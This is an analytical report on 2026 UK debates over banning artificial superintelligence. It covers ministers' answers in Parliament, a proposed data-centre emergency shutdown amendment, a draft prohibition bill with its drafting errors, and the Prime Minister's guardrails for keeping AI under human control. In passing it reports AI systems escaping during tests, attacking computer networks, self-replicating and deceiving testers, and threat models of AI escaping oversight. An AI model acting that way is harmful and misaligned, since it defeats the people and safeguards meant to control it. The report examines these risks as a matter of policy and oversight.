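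Lloyd did not mention the moratorium in her reply. She described the institute's tests and the alignment project, and said that the government was prepared to take further action but that she could not speculate about legislation. She then argued that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI "will keep us safest of all". *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) treated this as a way of dismissing Hunt's proposal. That ambition does conflict with a moratorium, but Lloyd also did not confirm, as the Labour peer Lord Stevenson had asked her to, that the government had no plan to suppress the development of superintelligence.

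### Three answers about timing and law

Ministers were inconsistent about how seriously to take the prospect of superintelligence. Lloyd said on 26 January that people were still debating whether it was achievable. Eight days later, in answer to Berger, Leong said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within a couple of years, which went further than his answer. Another peer expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all.

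Berger also asked for independent tests before and after companies release a model, and for a date for regulation. Leong replied that the government would "legislate where necessary", carefully and without stifling innovation, but gave no date. When asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the government again listed international forums. It answered a question about requiring companies to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, as California does, by talking about skills and investment.

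He did say something new about limits. The institute was testing advanced models "against clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception", according to Westminster Brief (2026). In ordinary usage a red line is something an authority will not tolerate. Leong did not say what would happen to a company whose model crossed one, and the institute had no legal power to stop a release. (He also said it had carried out more than 30 such tests in the last couple of months. In January he had given more than 30 models as its total so far.)

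These answers reflected a general policy of regulating AI "at the point of use", under which the medicines regulator deals with AI in medicine, the financial regulator with AI in finance, and so on. Clement-Jones interrupted Leong on 8 January to ask whether this let the developers of general-purpose AI avoid regulation. Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate. The objection is harder to answer for superintelligence than for chatbots, because campaigners fear that people might lose control of a system before anyone puts it to a particular use.

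A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would create a single AI regulator but would not prohibit superintelligence. The Lords debated it in June 2026. Leong had told peers in January that he personally thought one AI bill could hardly cover everything. In October the government was still resisting a single regulator, this time for cyber security, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

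### The shutdown amendment

On 8 January, Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Even the peer who had warned about al-Qaeda supported the idea of a kill switch and wanted Britain to offer one to the world if researchers could make it work. In March, Alex Sobel proposed a similar measure as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is a government bill to update the security rules for essential services and the digital companies they rely on.

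The amendment, new clause 12, would not have given ministers a switch immediately. It would have allowed them to make regulations that conferred "last-resort powers" on the secretary of state to shut down a data centre, or AI systems running in one. According to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the minister could use those powers only with reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions applied:

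- someone or something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously;
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life.

Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to comply would have been an offence. After a shutdown, operators would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. The minister would have had seven days to explain the decision to Parliament. If the minister had used the further powers to close premises or turn off systems because of a suspected offence, the operator could have asked the High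 Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

The clause mentions superintelligence only at the very end, and the shutdown power did not depend on the term. The government would have had to report every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including AI that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The clause adds that this includes "systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". This places superintelligent systems within a broader group of dangerous ones, without saying what makes a system superintelligent. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* therefore overstates what the clause does when it presents those words as a definition of superintelligence, possibly the first in any law.

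A more serious gap was that the clause covered only AI that someone had made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. If a far more dangerous model had escaped while a company was testing it in a British data centre, that might not have counted as an emergency. The Hugging Face attack in July began this way, during OpenAI's own tests. The clause did impose duties on data centres used for training, so the drafters had considered earlier stages of development, but they didn't extend the definition of an emergency to cover them.

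Sobel's eleven co-sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives (including the former science minister George Freeman), Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". But the power could also have been used against an ordinary AI system that criminals were using to attack hospitals, and this practical use probably helped him find supporters across the parties.

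The Commons debated the clause on 16 June along with many others. Sobel argued that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs voted on only three amendments that day, listed in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and Sobel's was not among them. The bill then passed to the Lords without the shutdown power.

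Clement-Jones revived the idea there. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called it a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure. By then the July incidents had made the scenario much less hypothetical, and Andy Burnham had become prime minister. Peers were also proposing smaller changes. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) explains that Kidron and Clement-Jones tabled one amendment only to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included generative AI.

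### Why the government refused, and what that shows

The government rejected the kill switch in September. According to a BBC report cited in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government said that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere or other countries developed a similar one.

This objection has some merit. American companies provide most of the leading models, as Leong had reminded peers in January, and a British shutdown power could not stop a system running in Texas. But the supporters wanted a way to stop an attack in progress, and some attacks could come from AI running in British data centres, so the power would be worth having even if it could not stop attacks from abroad. A better objection would have been that a shutdown could cut off hospitals and banks that depend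 on the same data centre, though the clause did let ministers switch off an individual AI system and leave the rest running.

In October the government tabled its own AI clause for the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October that would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports on what appears to be the same clause and says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers were therefore willing to take new powers over AI even though most of it is developed abroad, but they seem to have been more comfortable with powers to investigate than with a power to shut down data centres.

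The June outcome is poor evidence that a government which refuses an emergency shutdown power will never accept a ban, because governments routinely resist backbench amendments and MPs rejected all three that they voted on that day. The September refusal is better evidence, since ministers gave a reason and had just seen AI systems break into other companies' computers. They refused even a power that they could have chosen never to use. A law against developing superintelligence would restrict companies every day, and the same objection about systems abroad would apply to it if Britain acted alone.

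However, the objection does not apply to an international prohibition, which would also restrict developers abroad. If the government is concerned that other countries will build the same systems, it has a reason to seek the agreement that Fairfax asked for in January.

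## The UK bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence

Alex Sobel's bill would make developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. Sobel, the Labour backbencher behind the data centre shutdown amendment, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. It has little chance of becoming law because the government does not support it. But ControlAI drafted the bill in full, with 42 clauses, so anyone can check what a ban would forbid and who could be prosecuted.

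### Where the text came from

ControlAI published the draft the day before Sobel introduced the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped draft it. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as "a first step toward an international agreement".

MPs often introduce Ten Minute Rule bills with only a title and supply the text shortly before second reading, so Parliament's version may differ in places from ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The central provisions appear to be the same. The definition of superintelligence that Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes from the bill matches the draft almost word for word. The stated purpose also matches, although Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers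 ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, leaves "Security" out of the bill's title.

Before he introduced the bill, Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. It would therefore be "a threat actor in its own right", he wrote, as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. Nine months earlier, in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he had asked for regulation to steer companies away from "uncontrollable superintelligence". ControlAI's draft omits the word "uncontrollable" and would ban a superintelligence even if the developer could prove that it always obeyed.

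### What counts as superintelligence

Under clause 3, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). Clause 2 defines an AI system as a system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which covers almost anything built with machine learning.

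The definition does not mention intelligence. This fits Sobel's view of superintelligence as a hostile actor, and it means a court would not have to decide whether a machine is more intelligent than people. The American bill, by contrast, covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability as well as those able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

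The British definition is more accurately described as based on capabilities than on outcomes, as Mondaq has it. A system meets the definition if it is able to cause harm, even if it has never harmed anyone and does not aim to. The definition therefore covers obedient systems too. For the same reason, the draft has no procedure for lifting the ban once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, whereas the Future of Life Institute's Statement leaves room for that.

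Clause 3 could also cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. A program that did nothing but hack might qualify if it could shut down the electricity grid while evading the intelligence services. The draft joins the four authorities with "and", so it is unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all of them or just one. The drafters might be happy to ban such a program too, but it would be a cyber weapon rather than a superintelligence.

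### Resources, skills and accelerants

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so most of the draft deals with precursors, the things that bring one closer. ControlAI treats each type differently.

| Type of precursor | What ministers would have to include | What the draft does |
|---|---|---|
| Resources (clause 4) | Computing power for AI | Makes suppliers keep records and report suspicious use |
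| Skills (clause 5) | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Makes developers take precautions against improving these skills |
| Accelerants (clause 6) | Automated AI research and development | Bans work on them |

Computing power is relatively easy to monitor because it is measurable and AI developers need a great deal of it. The Home Secretary would choose which suppliers to regulate, starting with those that provide a large share of the country's computing power. Regulated suppliers would have to record who used their computers, how much computing power each customer used and, as far as the suppliers knew, what for. Every supplier, regulated or not, would have to report customers it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. The draft sets no limit on how much computing power anyone may use, probably because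 hospitals and banks need the same chips.

An AI system might use these skills to escape control by breaking into other computers, persuading people to help it, paying for what it needed or designing weapons. A system counts as having a skill only if it can use that skill "independently", with people contributing little or just carrying out its instructions. This excludes a chatbot that helps a human hacker with part of an attack.

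Clause 13 would require developers to filter their training data, avoid rewarding a model for these skills during training, and manage related abilities that might carry over. Before setting the detailed rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which dangers the rules addressed, how each precaution would help and why it went no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would then have to review that explanation at least every six months.

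ControlAI's strictest precursor rule is for automated AI research, because such research could lead to recursive self-improvement. Clause 14 would make it an offence to intentionally work on automated AI research, even if the work never produced a superintelligence. Andy Burnham has told MPs that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press.

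### Intent, recklessness and punishment

The main offence, in clause 7, is to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development, or to engage in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Clause 9 prohibits deploying or operating a superintelligent system.

The bill would not allow a defence based on good intentions, voluntary safety commitments or the work being a sideline to other research. Leading AI companies say that they are developing advanced AI to benefit people and that they have policies to manage the danger, so the bill would rule out their most obvious defences.

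Proving recklessness would normally be difficult, because English courts usually treat defendants as reckless only if they knew of the risk. Clause 8 also covers someone who failed to give the risk due consideration when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. The court would have to presume a substantial risk if the work had led to a material improvement in one of the four skills. It would also have to consider whether the defendant had ignored warnings. Mondaq quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who works on keeping Anthropic's models aligned with their users' interests, that puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. A prosecutor could use a post like that from a defendant's own staff as evidence of recklessness.

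An individual convicted of the main offence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater, the same limits as in the Online Safety Act 2023. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could pay up to £1 billion, plus nearly £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. Working on an accelerant would carry the same penalties.

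The court would also have to order the forfeiture and destruction of relevant models, data, code and hardware, including backups, unless investigators needed them as evidence. Fining a company would achieve little if somebody else could then use its model.

Clause 22 extends liability to individuals who are partly responsible for a company's offence. To avoid liability, an employee would have to prove that they did not intend the offence, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid taking part. ControlAI presumably wants engineers to refuse this work and directors to stop ordering it. Judges would have to consider a person's seniority, but only when sentencing.

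The draft would require ministers to set up one scheme for developers who report accidental breaches and another to protect whistleblowers.

### Inspections and emergency orders

The Home Secretary could send inspectors into a laboratory or data centre to copy records and test AI systems. These "challenge inspections" share their name with a procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors would not need a warrant but could not enter private homes. They could also forbid the company to watch the tests or keep the results, which would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

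A suspension notice could stop work if the Home Secretary reasonably believed that someone was breaking the law or was likely to, and that continuing the work could contribute to superintelligence. The draft sets no limit on how long a notice could last.

The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if a model's precursor skills were approaching a level that threatened national security, even if nobody had broken the law. The direction could last up to six months and be renewed, with an explanation to Parliament each time. The power would explicitly apply to systems that a company is still developing, which would fill a gap in Sobel's earlier shutdown amendment.

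However, the new draft leaves out the amendment's right to challenge some orders in the High Court. A company could still seek judicial review, but judges would mainly ask whether the minister had acted lawfully and rationally. Judicial review is therefore a weak safeguard against an order that could stop a business from operating for months.

The bill puts the Home Secretary in charge, which is unusual because the technology secretary normally handles AI policy. This choice fits ControlAI's argument that superintelligence is a security threat, like terrorism. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a defence and security think tank, also urges the government to treat the development of superintelligence as an unprecedented security threat.

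### Worked example: a London laboratory

Suppose a laboratory in London wants to build a better coding model. On Friday its researchers give an AI agent a target score and a budget of computing time. Over the weekend the agent devises changes to the training method, codes them, runs experiments at a data centre in Slough and uses the results to decide what to try next. On Monday the researchers read its summary.

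This would almost certainly be automated AI research under clause 6. The agent chose and carried out the experiments, and nobody approved its methods before each important stage. The laboratory set it up to do this, so the company and the researchers would have committed the clause 14 offence. A prosecutor would not need to show that the coding model was dangerous or that anyone wanted to build superintelligence.

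The same weekend's work could also lead to a charge under clause 7, which treats work on an accelerant as an activity designed to facilitate superintelligence. If the new model were much better at breaking into computers, as a better programmer might be, the court would have to presume that the laboratory had created a substantial risk. Failing to take the precautions that clause 13 requires would be a further offence.

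The data centre would also have to record the laboratory's use of its computers if the Home Secretary had chosen to regulate it. Whether or not it was regulated, its managers would have to report what the agent was doing if they suspected it. An inspector could then test the agent, and a suspension notice could halt the experiments.

The researchers could avoid the clause 14 offence by approving the agent's plans before each stage. This is the most practical part of the rule, because it allows AI to do much of the work as long as people direct it. But approval could easily become a formality if a tired researcher accepts a long plan after barely reading it. The drafters anticipated this problem with the four skills, where they disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". They should have repeated those words in the rule on automated research.

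### If the computing moves abroad

Renting computers in Norway instead of Slough would probably not protect the laboratory. Under clause 38, an activity takes place in the UK if a substantial part of its "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" takes place there. The researchers would still choose the target, set up the agent and review its work from London. The draft does not define "substantial", so a laboratory that moved the agent and most of the engineers abroad as well would have a much better defence.

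If the London company paid a separate team in Norway to do all the work and only received the finished model, that would probably be legal. The draft covers a foreign executive who directs a project in Britain, but it has no matching rule for a British executive who directs one overseas. It also says that nobody commits an offence solely because of activities carried out wholly abroad. A prosecutor could argue that the executive's decisions in London were a substantial organisational step, but this would be difficult if the executive had done little more than provide the money.

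Enforcement would also be harder once the computers were overseas. The Norwegian data centre would have no duty to keep records for the Home Secretary, and British inspectors could not enter it. The inspectors could still visit the London office, and the Home Secretary could order the staff there to stop.

A British ban could therefore push some research abroad without preventing it. To address this, clause 32 would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. Britain would have to host or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year. Parliament would receive an annual progress report, and the first would have to set out the government's negotiating aims. The government would also have to plan for a superintelligence appearing anywhere in the world and rehearse those plans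 every six months.

Parliament can require a minister to seek a treaty but cannot make other countries agree to one. A reluctant government could comply by holding the meetings and publishing the reports. The domestic ban, however, would apply even if the talks failed. That would put British AI companies at a disadvantage, although the UK might be more convincing when asking other countries to accept restrictions it had already accepted itself.

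### How would a court recognise superintelligence?

The bill's main offence concerns work towards superintelligence, so prosecutors could bring a case long before anyone finished building it. British law already does something similar with terrorism, where preparing an attack is a crime even if the attack never happens. A bomb attack is well understood, but experts do not agree on how to build superintelligence or how close anyone has come, so a jury would have trouble deciding whether a particular experiment was a step towards it.

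The precursor rules avoid this problem. A court could ask whether a model has become better at hacking, which expert witnesses could test, instead of whether it is on the way to superintelligence. But the drafters assume that better hacking brings superintelligence closer. This is disputed, and the improvement might only mean that someone has built a better hacking tool.

To convict someone of operating a superintelligence, the prosecution would have to prove that the system met the definition in clause 3. By then the system would be able to defeat the police and the government, so a trial might come too late. The ban on operating one makes sense as a warning, but prevention would depend mainly on the offences that apply earlier.

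### How far the ban would reach

California Insider quotes Miotti's claim that it is possible to restrict precursors while "leaving untouched many benign specialised AI applications". That is true of many applications, such as reading hospital scans or predicting the shape of a protein, but the draft would also affect ordinary work.

A system has the skill of acquiring money, for example, if it can independently control enough money or revenue to buy "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". Almost any sum would buy some kind of service. An investment firm that deliberately made its automated trading system much better could therefore be improving a precursor skill, which clause 7 treats as facilitating superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A court might well read the clause more narrowly to avoid an absurd result, but little in the wording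 supports that reading.

Security companies would have a similar problem. They use AI to attack their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A system that is good at this could also break in without permission, which is the capability the draft restricts. Dangerous technology, another of the four skills, includes designing vehicles and robots capable of causing physical harm, a description that fits nearly every vehicle.

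The rule on automated research also has no minimum size. A university student who asked an AI agent to improve a small tumour-detection model overnight could commit the same offence as a company running thousands of agents. A chip company could also commit it by letting an AI system design AI processors without human approval at each stage.

The draft would probably restrict general-purpose models the most. Programming and reasoning are useful for hacking and persuasion, so a developer that made a much better chatbot would find it hard not to improve at least one of the four skills. Clause 13 would require developers to manage this overlap with precautions proportionate to the risk. But the proportionality rule applies only to those precautions, and a developer that took all of them could still be prosecuted under clause 7. The draft might therefore stop British companies from developing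 leading general-purpose models well before any came close to superintelligence.

ControlAI may consider this drawback acceptable, but it could reduce it by applying the skills and research offences only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Ministers could update the limit to help address the usual objection that developers would train just below it and that more efficient methods would make it obsolete. Some loss of coverage would still be better than threatening students and traders with life imprisonment.

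### Mistakes in the draft

Several clauses refer to the wrong provision or to one that does not exist.

| Clause | What it refers to | What the drafters probably meant |
|---|---|---|
| 6(3) | Subsection (3), which is itself | Subsection (2), on automated research |
| 6(5) | Subsection (5), which is itself | Subsection (4), on adding accelerants |
| 18 | Clause 14(1), though clause 14 has no subsections | Clause 14 |
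| 20(1) | Clause 13(7), a duty on the minister | Clause 13(9), the offence of ignoring precautions |
| 25(2) | Clause 12(9), a power of the minister | Clause 12(10), the duty to report suspicions |
| 34(3) | Clause 36, for the meaning of "reporting period" | Clause 35 |

The two errors in clause 6 occurred because someone numbered the second subsection as if it were paragraph (c) of the first, so every later number is one too low. Most of the other errors look like similar leftovers from an earlier version.

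Courts can correct obvious drafting mistakes, but they are more cautious about doing so for criminal offences, so a defendant would certainly raise these. The mistake in clause 20 matters most because it attaches the fine for ignoring safety precautions to an offence that does not exist, which could leave the real offence without a clear penalty.

Renumbering would not fix two further problems in the draft. Whistleblowers would receive immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, on enforcement, but the ban on developing superintelligence is in Part 2. An engineer who reported a secret project could therefore have immunity for obstructing an inspector but not for having worked on the project, which defeats the purpose of protecting whistleblowers. The draft also defines a "material" improvement in a skill only for clause 13, although clauses 7 and 8 depend on the same word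 and carry much heavier penalties.

The bill's timetable also has problems. The Act would take effect three months after royal assent, the monarch's formal approval, but ministers would have six months to set up the schemes for whistleblowers and accidental breaches. For up to three months, people could face prosecution without the protection of those schemes. The precursor rules would have no effect until ministers made regulations to activate them, and the draft sets no deadline for those regulations. A government that disliked the law could leave much of it inactive until someone took the government to court.

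These errors suggest that the draft was not ready to become law, which is common for a backbench bill. A parliamentary committee could correct them all without changing the bill's purpose, so they are not an argument against prohibition.

### The letter to Burnham and the second reading

On 11 September, three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham to ask him to support it. The Guardian first reported the letter, and ControlAI published it. The signatories included 15 former ministers and came from several parties, including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. Among them were John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster, the former civil service head Robin Butler and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, according to Stan.

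The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement and to build "a coalition of the willing" against the threat. A prime minister can start such talks without passing a bill. Burnham later made control of AI the main goal of the presidency, but he did not adopt the signatories' demand for a ban. After Sobel introduced the bill, Darren Jones, another Labour MP, wrote his own open letter urging the United Nations to intervene in the unsafe development of superintelligence.

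The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, but said it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The Commons listed the second reading for Friday 13 November 2026, but a debate is not guaranteed because bills from the ballot take priority. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* attributes the low success rate of backbench bills to a shortage of parliamentary time.

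Sobel's bill would need both parliamentary time and a spending resolution from a minister, because its inspectors, emergency exercises and international meetings would cost public money. The government could stop the bill by doing nothing, even if a majority of backbenchers wanted the ban.

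## The UK government's answer: no ban, but a call for human control of AI

The British government has rejected a ban on superintelligence, but at the end of November Andy Burnham warned MPs that people might soon lose control of AI. He proposed four international guardrails, none of which would clearly stop a company from building superintelligence.

### Why ministers rejected the bill

Figueiredo reported that on 8 September, the day Alex Sobel introduced his bill, the government said that the bill was not the "right approach" and that the government was "exploring" narrower action against national security risks. Ministers and officials defended this position over the following weeks.

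The government defended its position partly by pointing out that Britain already had the AI Security Institute (AISI). Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, where he was a researcher, warning that developers of superintelligence themselves think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Cabinet Office responded to the resulting alarm by calling AISI "the best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

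The claim about money is plausible. The Associated Press puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's. But AISI can only test models that companies agree to show it, and Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. After the Hugging Face attack, a letter on UK Parliament's website asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments "remain sufficient". Burnham has since acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

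Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the government's position at Labour's party conference by saying that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading language model based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all such models (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

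Neither the shortage of data centres nor copyright law amounts to a ban. The shortage is a practical obstacle, and the government is trying to remove it by attracting more data centres. On copyright, John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other material, the owners can sue, but the developer has probably not committed a crime.

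Training abroad also makes a copyright claim much harder. Gregor Schmid, a partner at another law firm, Taylor Wessing, told Breese that the closest British test of this was Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK.

Copyright would be a strange way to ban superintelligence even if Narayan were right about the law. Copyright law does not distinguish between a superintelligence and a chatbot, so Britain would also have banned the leading models it wants its own companies to develop. The richest developers could probably afford the licences anyway. If building superintelligence were already illegal, Sobel's bill would be unnecessary, but that would not make it the wrong approach.

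### How far did ministers disagree?

By October the government was struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese. At the same conference where Narayan dismissed the need for a bill, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency and to follow this with a "new global code".

A government can seek international rules without passing a law at home, so these positions are compatible and are weak evidence of a dispute between the two men. Choosing which risks to prioritise was probably harder. Coxon's resignation had drawn attention to the risk of extinction, and there were reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. But AI was also causing more ordinary harm. Breese mentions its effects on mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to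 war, neither of which a law against superintelligence would address.

In his open letter that September, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty for "the regulated and safe development of superintelligence", which he said was "not a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour". Sobel also wanted an international agreement, but Jones's would have let companies build superintelligence under supervision.

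### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. It cited the "scale and seriousness" of the threats that AI systems pose to human rights, Mondaq reports. The committee based its proposals on three principles: equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and the right to an effective remedy.

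This is a call for binding regulation, and Mondaq's account of it mentions no prohibition on superintelligence. The call is unlikely to include one, because the committee set out to explore what regulation might be necessary to safeguard human rights as people develop and use AI, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, for example, that person needs a way to challenge the decision. Sobel's bill would not provide one, and a law that did would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Sobel nevertheless welcomed the pressure for legislation, saying that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose".

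Some campaigners who share the committee's concerns want to ban particular uses of AI. Open Rights Group's *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026) asks for bans on systems said to predict crime and on AI decisions about asylum, welfare and policing. A company could respect all of these red lines while developing superintelligence.

The government was due to respond to the committee by 14 November but had not published a response three days later. Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech, the usual occasion for announcing a major bill, before late 2027.

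### Burnham's warning to MPs

The Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees, questions the prime minister a few times a year. Burnham appeared before it on 30 November, days after a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not established who they were. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown of those reports.

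His larger warning was about AI that improves itself. After talking to AISI and the heads of AI companies, Burnham concluded that AI development might soon involve "little or no human at all", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AI could then improve in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

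Burnham used "tipping point" to mean two different things. In the Downing Street release, it means the moment AI begins to improve itself without human direction. He told the committee that AI could tip into causing significant harm, and Lynch and Corbett (2026), in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, took him to mean the point where it does more harm than good. The attack on a government department by criminals using AI is an example of the second kind of danger. It is not evidence that AI is escaping human control, although it did make MPs more likely to listen.

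It also seems to have changed Burnham's priorities. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI had looked "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it had taken both the attack and a letter from AISI to get him "truly exercised" about the subject.

### AISI's letter and its uncertainty

Burnham read part of that letter to the committee and asked AISI to publish it the same afternoon. The letter said its writers "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It said recursive self-improvement was becoming more likely because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models.

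The uncertainty applies to the whole conclusion. IBTimes UK describes AISI's uncertainty more narrowly, as being about the pace of progress, but AI could advance quickly while people also became better at controlling it. AISI was firmer about current safety research. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, it said existing techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

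That sentence matters more to the argument about prohibition than the forecast does, because someone who doubts that superintelligence is close can still accept that nobody has shown how to control it. Sobel had told the Commons much the same on 8 September, as Pinsent Masons reported. The government's own experts now came close to agreeing with him, though they did not say that control was impossible.

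AISI had also found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. This is good evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous in the hands of criminals, but only indirect evidence about self-improvement, because hacking a network and designing a better AI model are different tasks.

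### The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham wants governments to agree on four guardrails:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Openness:** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
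- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will try to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He admitted that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act.

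The G20 is a difficult place to make binding rules because it works by consensus and cannot enforce what its leaders agree. The Downing Street release does not say whether the compact would be a treaty. The United States is a member, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Burnham could probably persuade him to accept a statement of principles more easily than a ban, but a statement vague enough for every member to accept might not restrict anyone.

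At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee could settle the disagreements that Breese described, because ministers have to support a cabinet committee's decisions in public. Its purpose is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so it will have to promote the technology as well as control it.

He asked companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but did not announce a law on AI development. Most of the domestic measures are meant to help Britain withstand cyber attacks and would not affect how companies build their models. The government promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and to review whether the bill's rules should also cover government services. The Budget had provided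 another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

### How the plan differs from Sobel's bill

| | Burnham's plan | Sobel's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | AI that improves itself beyond human control | AI that can defeat the government and its security forces |
| What it forbids | No type of AI system | Superintelligence and automated AI research |
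| Information | Developers disclose risks and report incidents | Suppliers of computing power keep records and report suspicions |
| Outside checks | Independent experts | Government inspectors with legal powers |
| Stopping dangerous work | People can "step in", by unspecified means | Suspension notices and emergency orders |
| Penalties | None announced | Up to life imprisonment, and large fines |
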